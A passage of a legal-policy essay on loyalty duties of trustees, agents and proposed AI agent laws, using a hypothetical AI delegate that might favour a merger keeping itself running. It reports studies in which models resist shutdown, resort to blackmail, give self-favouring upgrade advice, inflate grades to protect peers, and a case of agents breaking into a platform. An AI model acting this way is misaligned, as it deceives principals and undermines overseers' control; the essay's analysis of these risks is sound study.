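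The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 17 April 2025, as SCOTUSblog's *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025) records. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the exemptions are defences, which the fiduciary must raise and prove. According to Law Week Colorado's *Unanimous US Supreme Court Sides With Cornell University Employees in ERISA Case*, she reasoned that Congress had set out the exemptions separately from the ban, in the usual form of a defence. She also thought it impractical to make employees rule out 21 statutory exemptions and hundreds of regulatory ones before they could sue.

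The ruling puts pension law closer to Langbein's general rule than to section 802(f).

| Rule | What the challenger must show | What the fiduciary must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Langbein's general rule | A conflict of interest | The transaction was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest |
| ERISA's ban on service deals with connected parties | The fiduciary caused the plan to enter a deal that it knew, or should have known, supplied goods, services or facilities between the plan and a connected party | An exemption, such as a reasonable arrangement for necessary services at no more than reasonable pay |
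| Section 802(f) on affiliated mutual funds | The trustee invested imprudently or put its own interests first | Nothing at the outset |

The services exemption requires an ERISA fiduciary to prove less than a best-interest rule would. A plan could meet it by paying a reasonable price for record-keeping that it needed, even if another firm would have done the work better. But an exemption does not defeat every claim. Reed Smith (1999), a law firm writing about the First Union retirement cases, explained that the federal exemption for companies that put their own funds in their employees' plans left the duties of loyalty and prudence in place.

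Bloomberg Government's *Cornell Workers Score SCOTUS Revival of Retirement Plan Suit* (2025) reports that Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the reading of the statute but expected "untoward practical results". Almost every plan hires outside firms, so a plaintiff could reach the stage of demanding documents by describing innocent conduct. Alito encouraged trial judges to make plaintiffs respond early, in writing, to a claimed exemption. Judges can also limit demands for documents, penalise baseless claims and order one side to pay the other's costs.

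The case concerned payments to outside service providers, so it did not settle how the exemptions apply to a fiduciary who deals for its own benefit, which a separate ERISA provision bans. Groom Law Group (2025) noticed language in the opinion suggesting that the exemptions might excuse that conduct too. If later courts agree, self-dealing fiduciaries will have more defences, but they will presumably still have to prove them.

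### Whom the exceptions served

Langbein considered whether banks had only lobbied for permission to earn more. He accepted that the industry promoted the mutual fund statutes and profited from them, but thought this could not be the whole explanation, because the same legislatures had kept rules that banks disliked, including a higher standard of care for professional trustees and minimum capital requirements. He added that the US Department of Labor, which is less exposed to such lobbying, had allowed pension plans to use affiliated funds since 1977. He also knew of no trend among lawyers to exclude such funds when drafting trusts. Langbein disclosed that he had occasionally advised a large mutual fund organisation and had helped draft section 802(f).

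His case is strong for the earlier forms of pooling. In 1927 a small trust had few other ways to diversify, and the bank that managed the trusts was the natural body to combine them, so banning the conflict would have meant losing most of the benefit of pooling.

The diversification argument is weaker for affiliated mutual funds, because by the 1990s a trustee could get the same diversification from an unaffiliated company. Langbein replied that settlors choose a trustee partly for its investment skill, and that a bank can save money by doing everything itself. These are good reasons to permit affiliated funds, but they do not explain why the beneficiary should also lose the presumption. A bank whose funds were cheaper or better could have proved it with published prices and fees. The Department of Labor's example does not support removing the presumption either, since after *Cunningham*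 a pension fiduciary who relies on an exemption has to show that it applies.

The survival of other strict rules is also weaker evidence than Langbein suggests. An industry can win on the point that matters most to its income without controlling a legislature, especially when the beneficiaries on the other side are scattered and may not know that the law is changing. Pool and colleagues' findings make it hard to believe that the remaining duties were enough, because the providers in their sample favoured their own failing funds while ERISA required plan fiduciaries to act solely in employees' interests. Most plausibly, pooling served beneficiaries, but the industry obtained easier terms for its own mutual funds than beneficiaries needed to give.

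By analogy, the benefits of combining households' purchases would not by themselves justify a merger that also benefits Alice's delegate. If no independent buying group could get Alice the same insurance discount, the delegate's position would resemble a bank's in 1927. If one could, it would resemble a bank's in 1997.

### Redeemable units and daily prices

A trustee who regrets investing in a mutual fund can sell the shares back to the fund at their current value, and a replacement trustee can do the same or keep them. The beneficiary may first have to persuade or replace the trustee, and the sale may be taxed, but the other investors do not have to agree and the fund continues. A single-successor merger may offer Alice no such exit. Even if its terms let her leave with a share of any money, she could not withdraw what the joint agent had learned from her records.

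A mutual fund also has a daily price based on the value of what it owns. Beneficiaries can compare the fund's performance with that of other funds, and researchers could measure how far the trustees' weak funds fell behind. A joint agent has no such price. It might get Alice a cheaper insurance policy while giving Bob's claims priority over hers, and her bills would show only the saving. To tell whether she was worse off overall, she would need to know what a delegate working for her alone would have obtained.

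## Powers of attorney and the proposed loyalty laws for AI agents

A principal can stop her agent's plan by saying no, whereas a trust beneficiary may have to go to court to stop a trustee's. Agency law therefore handles conflicts of interest mainly by requiring the agent to explain them and get the principal's consent. American statutes on powers of attorney are more lenient, and sometimes protect an agent who benefits without asking for consent. In 2026 a US senator and several scholars proposed duties of loyalty for AI agents. Their proposals differ on how to treat a merger that helps both Alice and her delegate.

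### Consent from a principal who can refuse

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules. An agent must act "loyally for the principal's benefit" in all matters connected with the relationship. More specific rules forbid an agent to take a material benefit from a third party through the agent's position, to deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, or to compete with the principal. They also forbid an agent to use the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. The specific rules make no exception for conduct that turned out well for the principal.

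A merger could break at least two of these rules. Alice's delegate would gain computing power from the other members, who are third parties, and would use her records to get it.

Alice's consent would cure this if the delegate acted in good faith, dealt fairly with her and disclosed every material fact that it knew or should have known. The delegate would have to tell her about the planned replacement, the extra computing power and the weights in the merger terms. An agent need not disclose facts that the principal has said she already knows or does not wish to know. A supplier might try to exploit that exception by giving users a button to skip the details.

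Consent must also concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) compares this consent to consent to an intentional wrong, which counts only if the person was actually willing for the conduct to happen, as a boxer is willing to take a punch. DeMott, who was the Restatement's lead drafter, stresses that choosing an agent is not consent to everything the agent later does. A clause in the delegate's sign-up terms allowing "mergers with compatible agents" would therefore probably fail, because a merger is unusual and Alice could not have known its terms when she signed up. British law gives the parties more freedom to agree on different duties, though *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) describes loyalty as a strong default there too.

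DeMott also distinguishes agents from fiduciaries who act as substitutes for the people they serve. An agent acts as an extension of the principal and must follow instructions as the principal would now want them understood. A delegate with good reason to think a merger would help Alice still has no authority to join if it knows she would refuse. Under Langbein's rule, a trustee in that position could join and defend the decision later.

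The joint agent also would not automatically inherit the delegate's authority. When an agent that is a company ceases to exist, its authority ordinarily ends. By analogy, Alice and the other principals would have to appoint the joint agent themselves. Under the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a model statute for American states, an agent may name a successor if the principal has granted that power. A delegate that arranges a single-successor merger is in effect naming its own successor, which may be partly the delegate itself.

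Alice could also revoke the joint agent's authority over her affairs, regardless of the merger terms, unless she had given it in one of the few irrevocable forms, such as security for a debt. Revocation would not bring back her old delegate. Until she revoked, the joint agent would have to deal fairly with each principal in any transaction between its principals, and tell each that it was acting for the others. It could not get the best possible result for both Alice and Bob when they wanted the same thing, so the agency rule requires candour and fairness instead.

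### Section 114(d): agents who also benefit

A power of attorney is a document that authorises an agent to handle the principal's affairs, and a durable one stays in force after the principal loses mental capacity. The agent is often a relative with interests of her own. For example, a daughter might spend $12,000 of her mother's money on a new roof for a house they own together. The mother needs the repair, but it also protects the daughter's half of the house.

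Under section 114(d) of the uniform act, as enacted in West Virginia, an agent who acts carefully, competently and diligently in the principal's best interest is "not liable solely because the agent also benefits from the act". The same protection applies if the agent has a conflicting interest in the principal's property or affairs.

This is close to Langbein's rule because it allows the agent to gain and makes the principal's best interest the test. The Michigan Legislature's version is even closer because it compares the agent with a prudent person dealing with someone else's property. It also takes account of any special skills for which the principal chose the agent. By analogy, a delegate that its supplier advertises as an insurance expert would have to meet a higher standard than a nephew with no special expertise.

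Section 114(d) is easier on the fiduciary than Langbein's rule in one respect, because it does not presume disloyalty. Under this section, a conflict alone does not make the agent liable, but the section does not specify who must prove that the agent was careful and served the principal's best interest. It covers only liability, so a principal might still argue that a court should undo the transaction.

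The act is stricter on the agent in another respect. Utah's 2019 version, which LegalFix reproduces, requires an agent to follow the principal's expectations if the agent knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. If Alice had told her delegate never to pool her records, it could not defend a merger by proving that she saved money.

The main objection to section 114(d) is that the principal may be incapacitated. Agency law can be less strict about conflicts of interest when the principal can ask questions, refuse consent and dismiss the agent, but a mother with dementia can do none of these. Her daughter, acting as her agent, is then in much the same position as a trustee, but has more freedom to benefit than trust law would give her. Because the section doesn't presume disloyalty, a brother who suspects her of overspending on the house has to show more than that she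 owns half of it.

Under the act, a court can appoint a guardian, to whom the agent must then account, and can limit or end the agent's authority. But somebody has to suspect a problem and go to court first. A ban on conflicts would rule out many of the relatives whom people most want as agents. Whitton (2013), the uniform act's lead drafter, suggests a more precise solution, which is to adjust the agent's duties in the power of attorney to fit what the principal expects the agent to do. People often fail to do this, so an agent who carries out the principal's wishes may breach the standard duty of loyalty by accident. A mother who expects her daughter to maintain their shared house could write that into the document. This would authorize roof repairs without excusing conflicts that the mother never considered.

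Alice falls between the two kinds of principal. She can refuse a merger, but she can't see which alternatives her delegate examined and rejected, so her power to refuse protects her less than it would with a human agent she could observe.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. He is the only sponsor listed, and the bill was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It was pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it.

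The bill is largely about competition. Online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to give access to AI agents that their users choose. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees the appeal of agents independent of the platforms, because they could find people better deals and help them get past manipulative web design. In exchange for access, the agents would owe duties to their users.

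In *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), Warner's office describes these as a "duty of loyalty" and promises agents that act in a user's best interest. The operative words in the office's discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), are narrower. An agent must not manage a user's affairs in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". In the draft, a "custodial user agent" is an AI agent that a user has authorised to deal with a large platform. Under this no-detriment rule, the agent may gain as long as the user does not lose.

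How much the clause would protect Alice depends on what counts as a detriment. Suppose she pays $2,000 a year for insurance. The merger would cut this to $1,800 and keep her delegate running. An independent buying group would charge her $1,700 and do nothing for the delegate. The merger would therefore save her $200 a year, which is $100 less than she could save with the buying group. The draft does not define "detriment", so a regulator who compared the merger only with her present bill could find that it satisfied the clause. Under a best-interest rule, the delegate would have to justify passing over the cheaper offer. Under the sole-interest rule, Alice could undo the merger regardless of the price.

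Other duties in the draft would narrow the gap. An agent must use the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person, who would presumably look at more than one buying group. It must not cause reasonably foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It may use her data only as far as its services reasonably require.

The draft also bears directly on mergers, because it bars an agent from transferring a user's authority to another company's AI system without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization". The recipient must also owe the user the same duties. Terms that locked Alice into a joint agent would break this rule. But the restriction applies to a transfer to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity". A supplier that ran the joint agent itself could argue that "operated by another entity"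 limits every item in that list, so the rule did not cover the change.

Users cannot waive any of these duties. Under ordinary agency law, Alice could knowingly let her delegate gain at her expense, perhaps to help a neighbour who would benefit from the merger. The draft would forbid this even with her full consent. It is therefore stricter than agency law about conflicts that hurt the user, and more lenient about those that do not.

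The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, would enforce the duties. It could remove a provider from its register or seek fines, and a breach affecting a thousand households would count as a thousand violations. Alice could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives her no right to sue and no claim to the delegate's gain. An independent body could certify an agent, which would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent had complied. This reverses Langbein's presumption, because a certified delegate would be presumed to have complied even if it had an obvious stake.

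Agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to users on request. These records might be too long for users to read themselves. When he introduced the bill, Warner cited an attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. If delegates negotiating a merger wrote a similar amount, Alice would need another AI system to read the records for her.

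The firm also points out that the bill does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user. If the delegate accepted the merger without asking Alice, other law would have to determine whether she was bound by it.

### Duties on the companies

In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief published in August 2026, Genasci Smith, Wu and King propose placing the duty on developers, which train the models behind AI agents, and on deployers, which offer the agents to users. These companies would have to act in users' best interests within the delegated task, "free from undisclosed conflicts of interest". Congress would impose the duty by statute, beginning with sectors such as healthcare and finance. As under ERISA, the duty would apply to a company only to the extent that it performed the relevant function.

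The wording permits a conflict if the company has disclosed it and the agent still serves the user's best interests. Genasci Smith and colleagues do not think disclosure alone is enough, because users may never see the options an agent rejected. Their example is a travel agent program that books a hotel affiliated with its company without mentioning cheaper hotels with better reviews.

They derive four more specific obligations from the general duty, and these vary in strictness:

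- Companies should disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- They must not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine the user's interests". This is close to a no-detriment rule.
- They should use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else. As in *Boardman v Phipps*, it would make no difference that the user had lost nothing.
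- They should get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

A merger would probably involve all four. If the supplier planned to train new models on the pooled records, it would need Alice's consent, even if the merger was otherwise excellent for her. The brief does not specify who would have to prove that a conflicted recommendation served the user, a question that took up much of the debate between Langbein and his critics.

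*AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, an April 2026 article by Marks, takes a stricter view of conflicts. Loyalty would "bar self-dealing, kickback arrangements, and the exploitation of emotional reliance". The deployer would bear the duty and could not escape it through standard terms of service. The bar on self-dealing is closest to the sole-interest rule, and would make a merger that enriched the supplier suspect even if Alice gained. The ban on exploiting emotional reliance could also apply to a delegate that asked Alice to join so that nobody would switch it off.

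Marks thinks that courts can impose these duties now, whereas Genasci Smith and colleagues think that legislation is necessary, though they are partly discussing different legal routes. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that agency law would cover the companies, because it requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. In a case DeMott describes, customers of the travel website Priceline named a price for a hotel room, and Priceline accepted only if it could get a room for less, then kept the difference without telling them. An agent who did that would plainly have breached the duty of loyalty, but the customers lost because the court did not accept that Priceline was their agent.

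Marks relies instead on courts' older practice of recognising fiduciary relationships case by case. A judge would look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation, and how users relied on it. If a delegate told Alice she could trust it to look after her affairs, that might create a duty for its supplier. This approach could cover cases that agency law misses, but a company would not know in advance whether it owed the duty. A statute would be clearer and seems the better way to govern something as consequential as a merger, though it would not help Alice until Congress passed it.

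### Whose gain the rules would cover

The texts differ in whose gain they address as well as in how they treat a merger that helps both sides.

| Text | Closest rule | Result if the merger helps Alice and her delegate | Gain that the wording addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement of Agency | Sole interest, unless the principal consents | Allowed with her informed consent | The agent's |
| Section 114(d) | Best interest, without a presumption against the agent | No liability merely for the gain, if the agent was careful and served her best interest | The agent's |
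| AI AGENT Act draft | No detriment | Allowed, unless it breaches another duty | The software's, read literally |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Best interest, with disclosure | Allowed if it is in her best interest and the company has disclosed its conflicts | The developer's or deployer's |
| Marks | Sole interest | Doubtful if the deployer gains | The deployer's |

The draft AI AGENT Act defines a custodial user agent as "a software-based agent" and separately defines its provider as the entity that operates or offers it. Taken literally, the no-detriment clause forbids the software, but not the company, to benefit at the user's expense. Riedl and Desai's shopping agent, which overpaid because of its company's deal with a seller, would not violate that clause, though it would probably breach the duties against foreseeable harm and imprudence. Warner almost certainly did not mean to leave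 out the most common kind of conflict, and Davis Wright Tremaine reads the duties as effectively binding providers too.

Whether or not it was intended, this is the only one of the three AI proposals whose wording directly covers a gain to the AI system itself. The FTC would still have to decide what it means for software to benefit. More computing power might count, since it makes the system more capable. Continuing to run is less clearly a benefit, and the draft contains no guidance.

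Genasci Smith and colleagues considered placing the duty on the software and rejected it. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody could enforce the duty against it, and it has no assets to pay a judgment. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues proposed would meet both objections, but no law provides for one yet. Placing the duty on companies is the sensible choice for now, but it could miss the conflict in Alice's case, where the supplier wants to retire the delegate. If the supplier earns nothing from the merger, it has no referral fee or revenue-sharing deal to disclose, even though the delegate's advice may be biased towards its own survival.

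A best-interest duty on the supplier would still apply, because it concerns how well the agent served Alice and does not require finding out who stood to gain. The supplier could avoid a strict rule more easily, by truthfully saying that it had no conflict. Legislators could prevent this by treating any merger that keeps the recommending delegate running as a conflict in itself, much as Judge Friendly treated the Grumman officers' interest in their jobs.

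None of this would help Alice much if she ran the delegate herself. The AI AGENT Act draft counts a user who operates her own agent as its provider, so Alice would be responsible for making the software loyal to her. The Stanford proposal would apply to a company only when that company controlled the agent. If Alice downloaded an open-source delegate and ran it on her own computer, perhaps no company would owe her the duty.

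## Experiments on AI systems that act to preserve themselves

Judge Friendly could assume that the Grumman officers cared about their jobs because most people do. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues deny that software has a comparable motive. They argue that agency law uses people's self-interest to keep them loyal, since a disloyal agent may lose income, reputation or even liberty, and that an AI agent can lose none of these. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, states more bluntly that AI agents have "no self-preserving motives or reputational stakes".

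Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI agent's disloyalty comes from its provider, which can build its own interests into the agent's training and instructions, or from outsiders who manage to give the agent orders. If this is right, Alice should look for conflicts of interest at her provider and need not worry that the merger would keep her delegate running.

### Why most goals favour survival

The opposing argument, which Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 and researchers now call instrumental convergence, is that software can have a reason to keep running even if it doesn't fear death. Suppose Alice's delegate has a single goal, to keep her insurance costs low, which it can pursue only while it runs. If it expects to save her $300 next year and expects its replacement to save her $250, then by its own estimate shutting down would lose her $50 in savings. Its goal therefore gives it a reason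 to keep running, and also to seek more computing power, to compare more policies, and other households' records, to bargain better. A delegate that booked holidays would have similar reasons.

In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues formalized the idea mathematically, showing that in a class of simplified decision problems, the best strategies tend to keep options open. In a toy example, one of ten possible outcomes follows from shutting down and the other nine require the agent to stay on. If every ranking of the ten is equally likely, the top-ranked outcome requires staying on nine times out of ten.

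However, developers do not choose a delegate's goals at random, and the argument can also give a delegate reason to accept replacement. If it expected its replacement to save Alice $400, a delegate trying to save her money would have reason to step aside. A conflict with Alice therefore arises only if the delegate's goal differs from hers or it overrates itself.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

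In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the rate reached 97% in one case, even with explicit instructions not to interfere.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind, mainly on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

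| Instructions to the model | Share of runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model should comply | 84% |
| Complying with the shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

The low first figure overstates the resistance, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any delay as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs for each.

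Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were trying to finish the maths and did not know which instruction took priority. Many also suspected that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This possibility appeared in Gemini's written reasoning in 89% of the cases where it had received advance warning and still failed to comply. Palisade's clearer instructions had not removed all the resistance, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that their own instructions worked better in the same environment. They accepted that a mild preference for survival might remain.

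In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small one-week replication, o4-mini interfered with shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs under Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 under clearer ones. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

In the discussion beneath the DeepMind post, a critic replied that the theory predicted this behaviour, because shutdown would have kept the model from achieving its goal. The critic added that clear instructions could suppress one such behaviour at a time, but developers could not list every such behaviour. One of the researchers answered that a motive that disappears when the user states the right priority is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task.

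The explanation based on unfinished tasks is less reassuring for a delegate with standing authority, because such a delegate always has another task, such as a claim to settle or a lease to renew. The last row of the table describes a model that has completed its work, so it never applies to this delegate. Alice's supplier could instruct the delegate to accept replacement, but the delegate could comply fully and still recommend a merger that would make the replacement unnecessary.

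### Replacement with no task at stake

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had AI models work for a fictional company, where they learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace them. In one version, the models had no assigned goal and the company had told them that the new system had the same priorities. In a passage quoted in the same discussion, Anthropic reported that most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail.

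Some of the models reasoned that their shutdown must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others did not believe that the new system had the same priorities, and a few wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up all contributed. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in practice, and that none of the research groups it discusses claims that today's models have a stake in their own existence.

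Models behave much better in less dramatic settings. Elstner describes four realistic settings in which agents had opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals from change. The rate of scheming was close to zero for every model, and the highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Instructions written to make the agents more driven could raise the rate sharply, but instructions taken from real products rarely did.

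Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether an agent seeks more capability, because it includes opportunities to acquire resources. The near-zero result is good news for Alice, but scheming is an extreme form of disloyalty. A delegate could still overstate the case for a merger while recommending it openly in its ordinary work.

### Judging the same upgrade from both sides

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace an installed AI system with a newer one. Each of their 1,000 invented scenarios gave test scores for both systems, and the newer one scored higher on average by up to five percentage points. Every model judged each scenario twice, once in the role of the installed system and once as its proposed replacement.

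A model may reasonably think that a gain of 1.5 points does not justify the disruption, but then it should give that answer in both roles. Migliarini and colleagues defined the self-preservation rate as the share of scenarios in which a model favoured itself both times, opposing the upgrade as the installed system and supporting it as the replacement. The rate exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models.

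| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without extended reasoning | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

The biased models cited switching costs and operational risks that were not in the scenario when they were in the role of the installed system, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when they were in the role of the replacement. The bias was greatest when the two systems' scores were less than two points apart and either answer was easy to defend.

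As a control, Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge the two systems as outside evaluators. The evaluators often kept the old system when the gain was small, so some of the reluctance was ordinary caution. When the gain was larger, they chose the replacement. Among the most biased models, it was the answers given as the installed system that differed from the evaluators' choice.

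Role-play could explain much of this. A model told that it is the installed system may argue for that system because the role calls for it, and Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their rate measures choices, not motives. But Alice would receive the same slanted advice whether or not her delegate was playing a role. Her delegate really is the installed system, so a researcher would not need to assign it that role.

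A low rate of self-preservation does not guarantee good judgement either. When Migliarini and colleagues used published test results and the models' own names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement in 51% to 100% of trials for nearly every challenger, including some with weaker scores. It may have been deferring to whatever was proposed. A delegate like that might also agree too readily to a merger proposed by another household's delegate.

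### Copies, successors and joint agents

Several of these experiments tested whether a model's behavior depends on what would replace it, though none offered a model a merger. In trials by Migliarini and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although the Claude model had the stronger profile. In another test, they described the replacement as a fine-tuned (further trained) version of the installed model. This cut one Qwen model's self-preservation rate from 76.6% to 67.9%. The rate for its reasoning version fell further, from 33.2% to 16.7%, but that version's results varied so much between runs that the size of the fall is uncertain.

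In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) found that five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did not prefer to be replaced by an identical copy. They approved their own shutdown in 47% of answers when an identical copy would take over, and in 58% when an unrelated system would. The models treated the identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers.

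Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights, another that it was the process currently running, and others that they were their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training changed the models' choices, even though the dialogues contained no wishes or recommended actions.

| What the model learned that it was | Approved an identical replacement | Approved an unrelated replacement | Made its successor a continuation of itself |
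|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 43% |
| The running process | 11% | 5% | 10% |

In the test reported in the last column, the models had to configure a more capable successor on an operator's behalf. Untrained models almost always configured the successor to follow the operator. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences configured it as a continuation of themselves nearly half the time.

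If these results carry over to mergers, a delegate's stake may depend on how its supplier has described it. A delegate that identifies with its goal could consider itself to survive in a joint agent that has the same goal. One that identifies with the running process would gain nothing from a single-successor merger, which shuts that process down, but it could gain from a coalition. The evidence is thin, since Hao and Ho's models chose between options in hypothetical situations and each version came from a single training run.

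A supplier could also create the stake directly. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models to argue against shutdown by pointing to accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work, then tested them in 36 conversations about events such as replacement and migration. Training on rewritten answers that explained why continued operation mattered had the strongest effect. An honest delegate might give Alice the same reasons, because she would be worse off without its knowledge of her affairs. She could not tell from the reasons alone whether the delegate had weighed that loss fairly.

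### Protecting other agents

A merger would also affect Bob's delegate, which may be due for replacement too. Yujin Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that models sometimes protect other AI agents from shutdown, and do so more often when they have worked well with those agents. *Peer preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five of the original eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

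In a typical scenario, the model graded another agent's work, knowing that a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. A file or memory summary described the history between them, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Some models inflated the grade or interfered with the shutdown in other ways, and some Claude models openly refused the task as unethical. The replication, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history, confirmed that a better history usually led to more protection, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different results when they reran that model.

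The researchers then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across the four models in this test, the rate of protection did not differ significantly between the human and the agent. The behaviour looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague than solidarity among machines. Researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford found that agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian news item that relies on the German newspaper *Bild*.

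Alice's delegate would still have a conflict of interest if it wanted to help a colleague. If it had worked with Bob's delegate for a year and knew that the merger would save Bob's delegate, it might recommend the merger partly for that reason. A human agent who steered a client's business to a struggling friend would breach the duty of loyalty, even if the agent earned nothing.

### Measures that make replacement matter less

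In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. These commitments were partly a response to models trying to avoid shutdown, and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 as an example. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values, and misbehaved when it had no other means of objecting.

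Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still use the model and that the company publishes essays written by it. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, because the cost rises with each one it keeps available. The Decoder reported that critics complained that such gestures make models seem human and that caution has become hard to distinguish from marketing. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still includes the promise to preserve weights, and it also lists the current Claude Fable 5.2.

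Preserving weights would do little about the motive that Omohundro described. A model in storage cannot lower anyone's insurance costs, so a delegate with that goal would have nearly as much reason to avoid storage as deletion. The promise also covers only the model, not what a particular delegate has learned about Alice. Her supplier could do more by committing to transfer those records to the new system whether or not she joins the merger. Losing the records would then no longer be a valid reason to keep the old delegate, or one that a biased delegate could exaggerate.

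Direct instructions also help. Telling the Qwen model that it should accept replacement reduced its self-preservation rate from 76.6% to 32.1%, and the rate for its reasoning version from 33.2% to 3.2%. Training might change the underlying disposition. *Existential Indifference* proposes fine-tuning models to accept their own end, and predicts that they would not resist shutdown. But Migliarini and colleagues warn developers not to train models to score well on their test, because this could hide the bias without removing its cause.

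One of these measures, describing a successor as a continuation of the present system, made some models more willing to accept the successor. That is useful when the supplier wants to install an upgrade. But if the successor is a joint agent created by a merger, the same description could make the delegate too ready to recommend the merger.

### Presuming a temptation that nobody can prove

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards self-preservation but has serious weaknesses. The rating does not mean that the risk is small. No study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. They add that their selection of studies probably favoured striking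 positive results.

The newer experiments have similar weaknesses. None of the models named in them is as advanced as Claude Fable 5.2, so their results may not be a reliable guide to newer models. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", partly because of recent incidents.

Many models give different advice about an upgrade when they are the system it would replace. A rule-maker cannot conclude that AI systems want to survive, and Cheong and colleagues may be right that they have no such motive. But a principal needs protection from this difference in advice, whatever causes it.

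Trust law presumes that a trustee is tempted based on the trustee's position alone. An AI system's motives are at least as hard to see as a trustee's, but AI systems vary much more in how likely they are to be biased. On the same test, one model favoured itself in 3.5% of scenarios and another in 77.7%, and the rate rose from 20.3% to 61.3% between two successive versions of GPT-5. Presuming bias would be unfair to some delegates, but an exemption based on a test result could be out of date after the delegate's next update.

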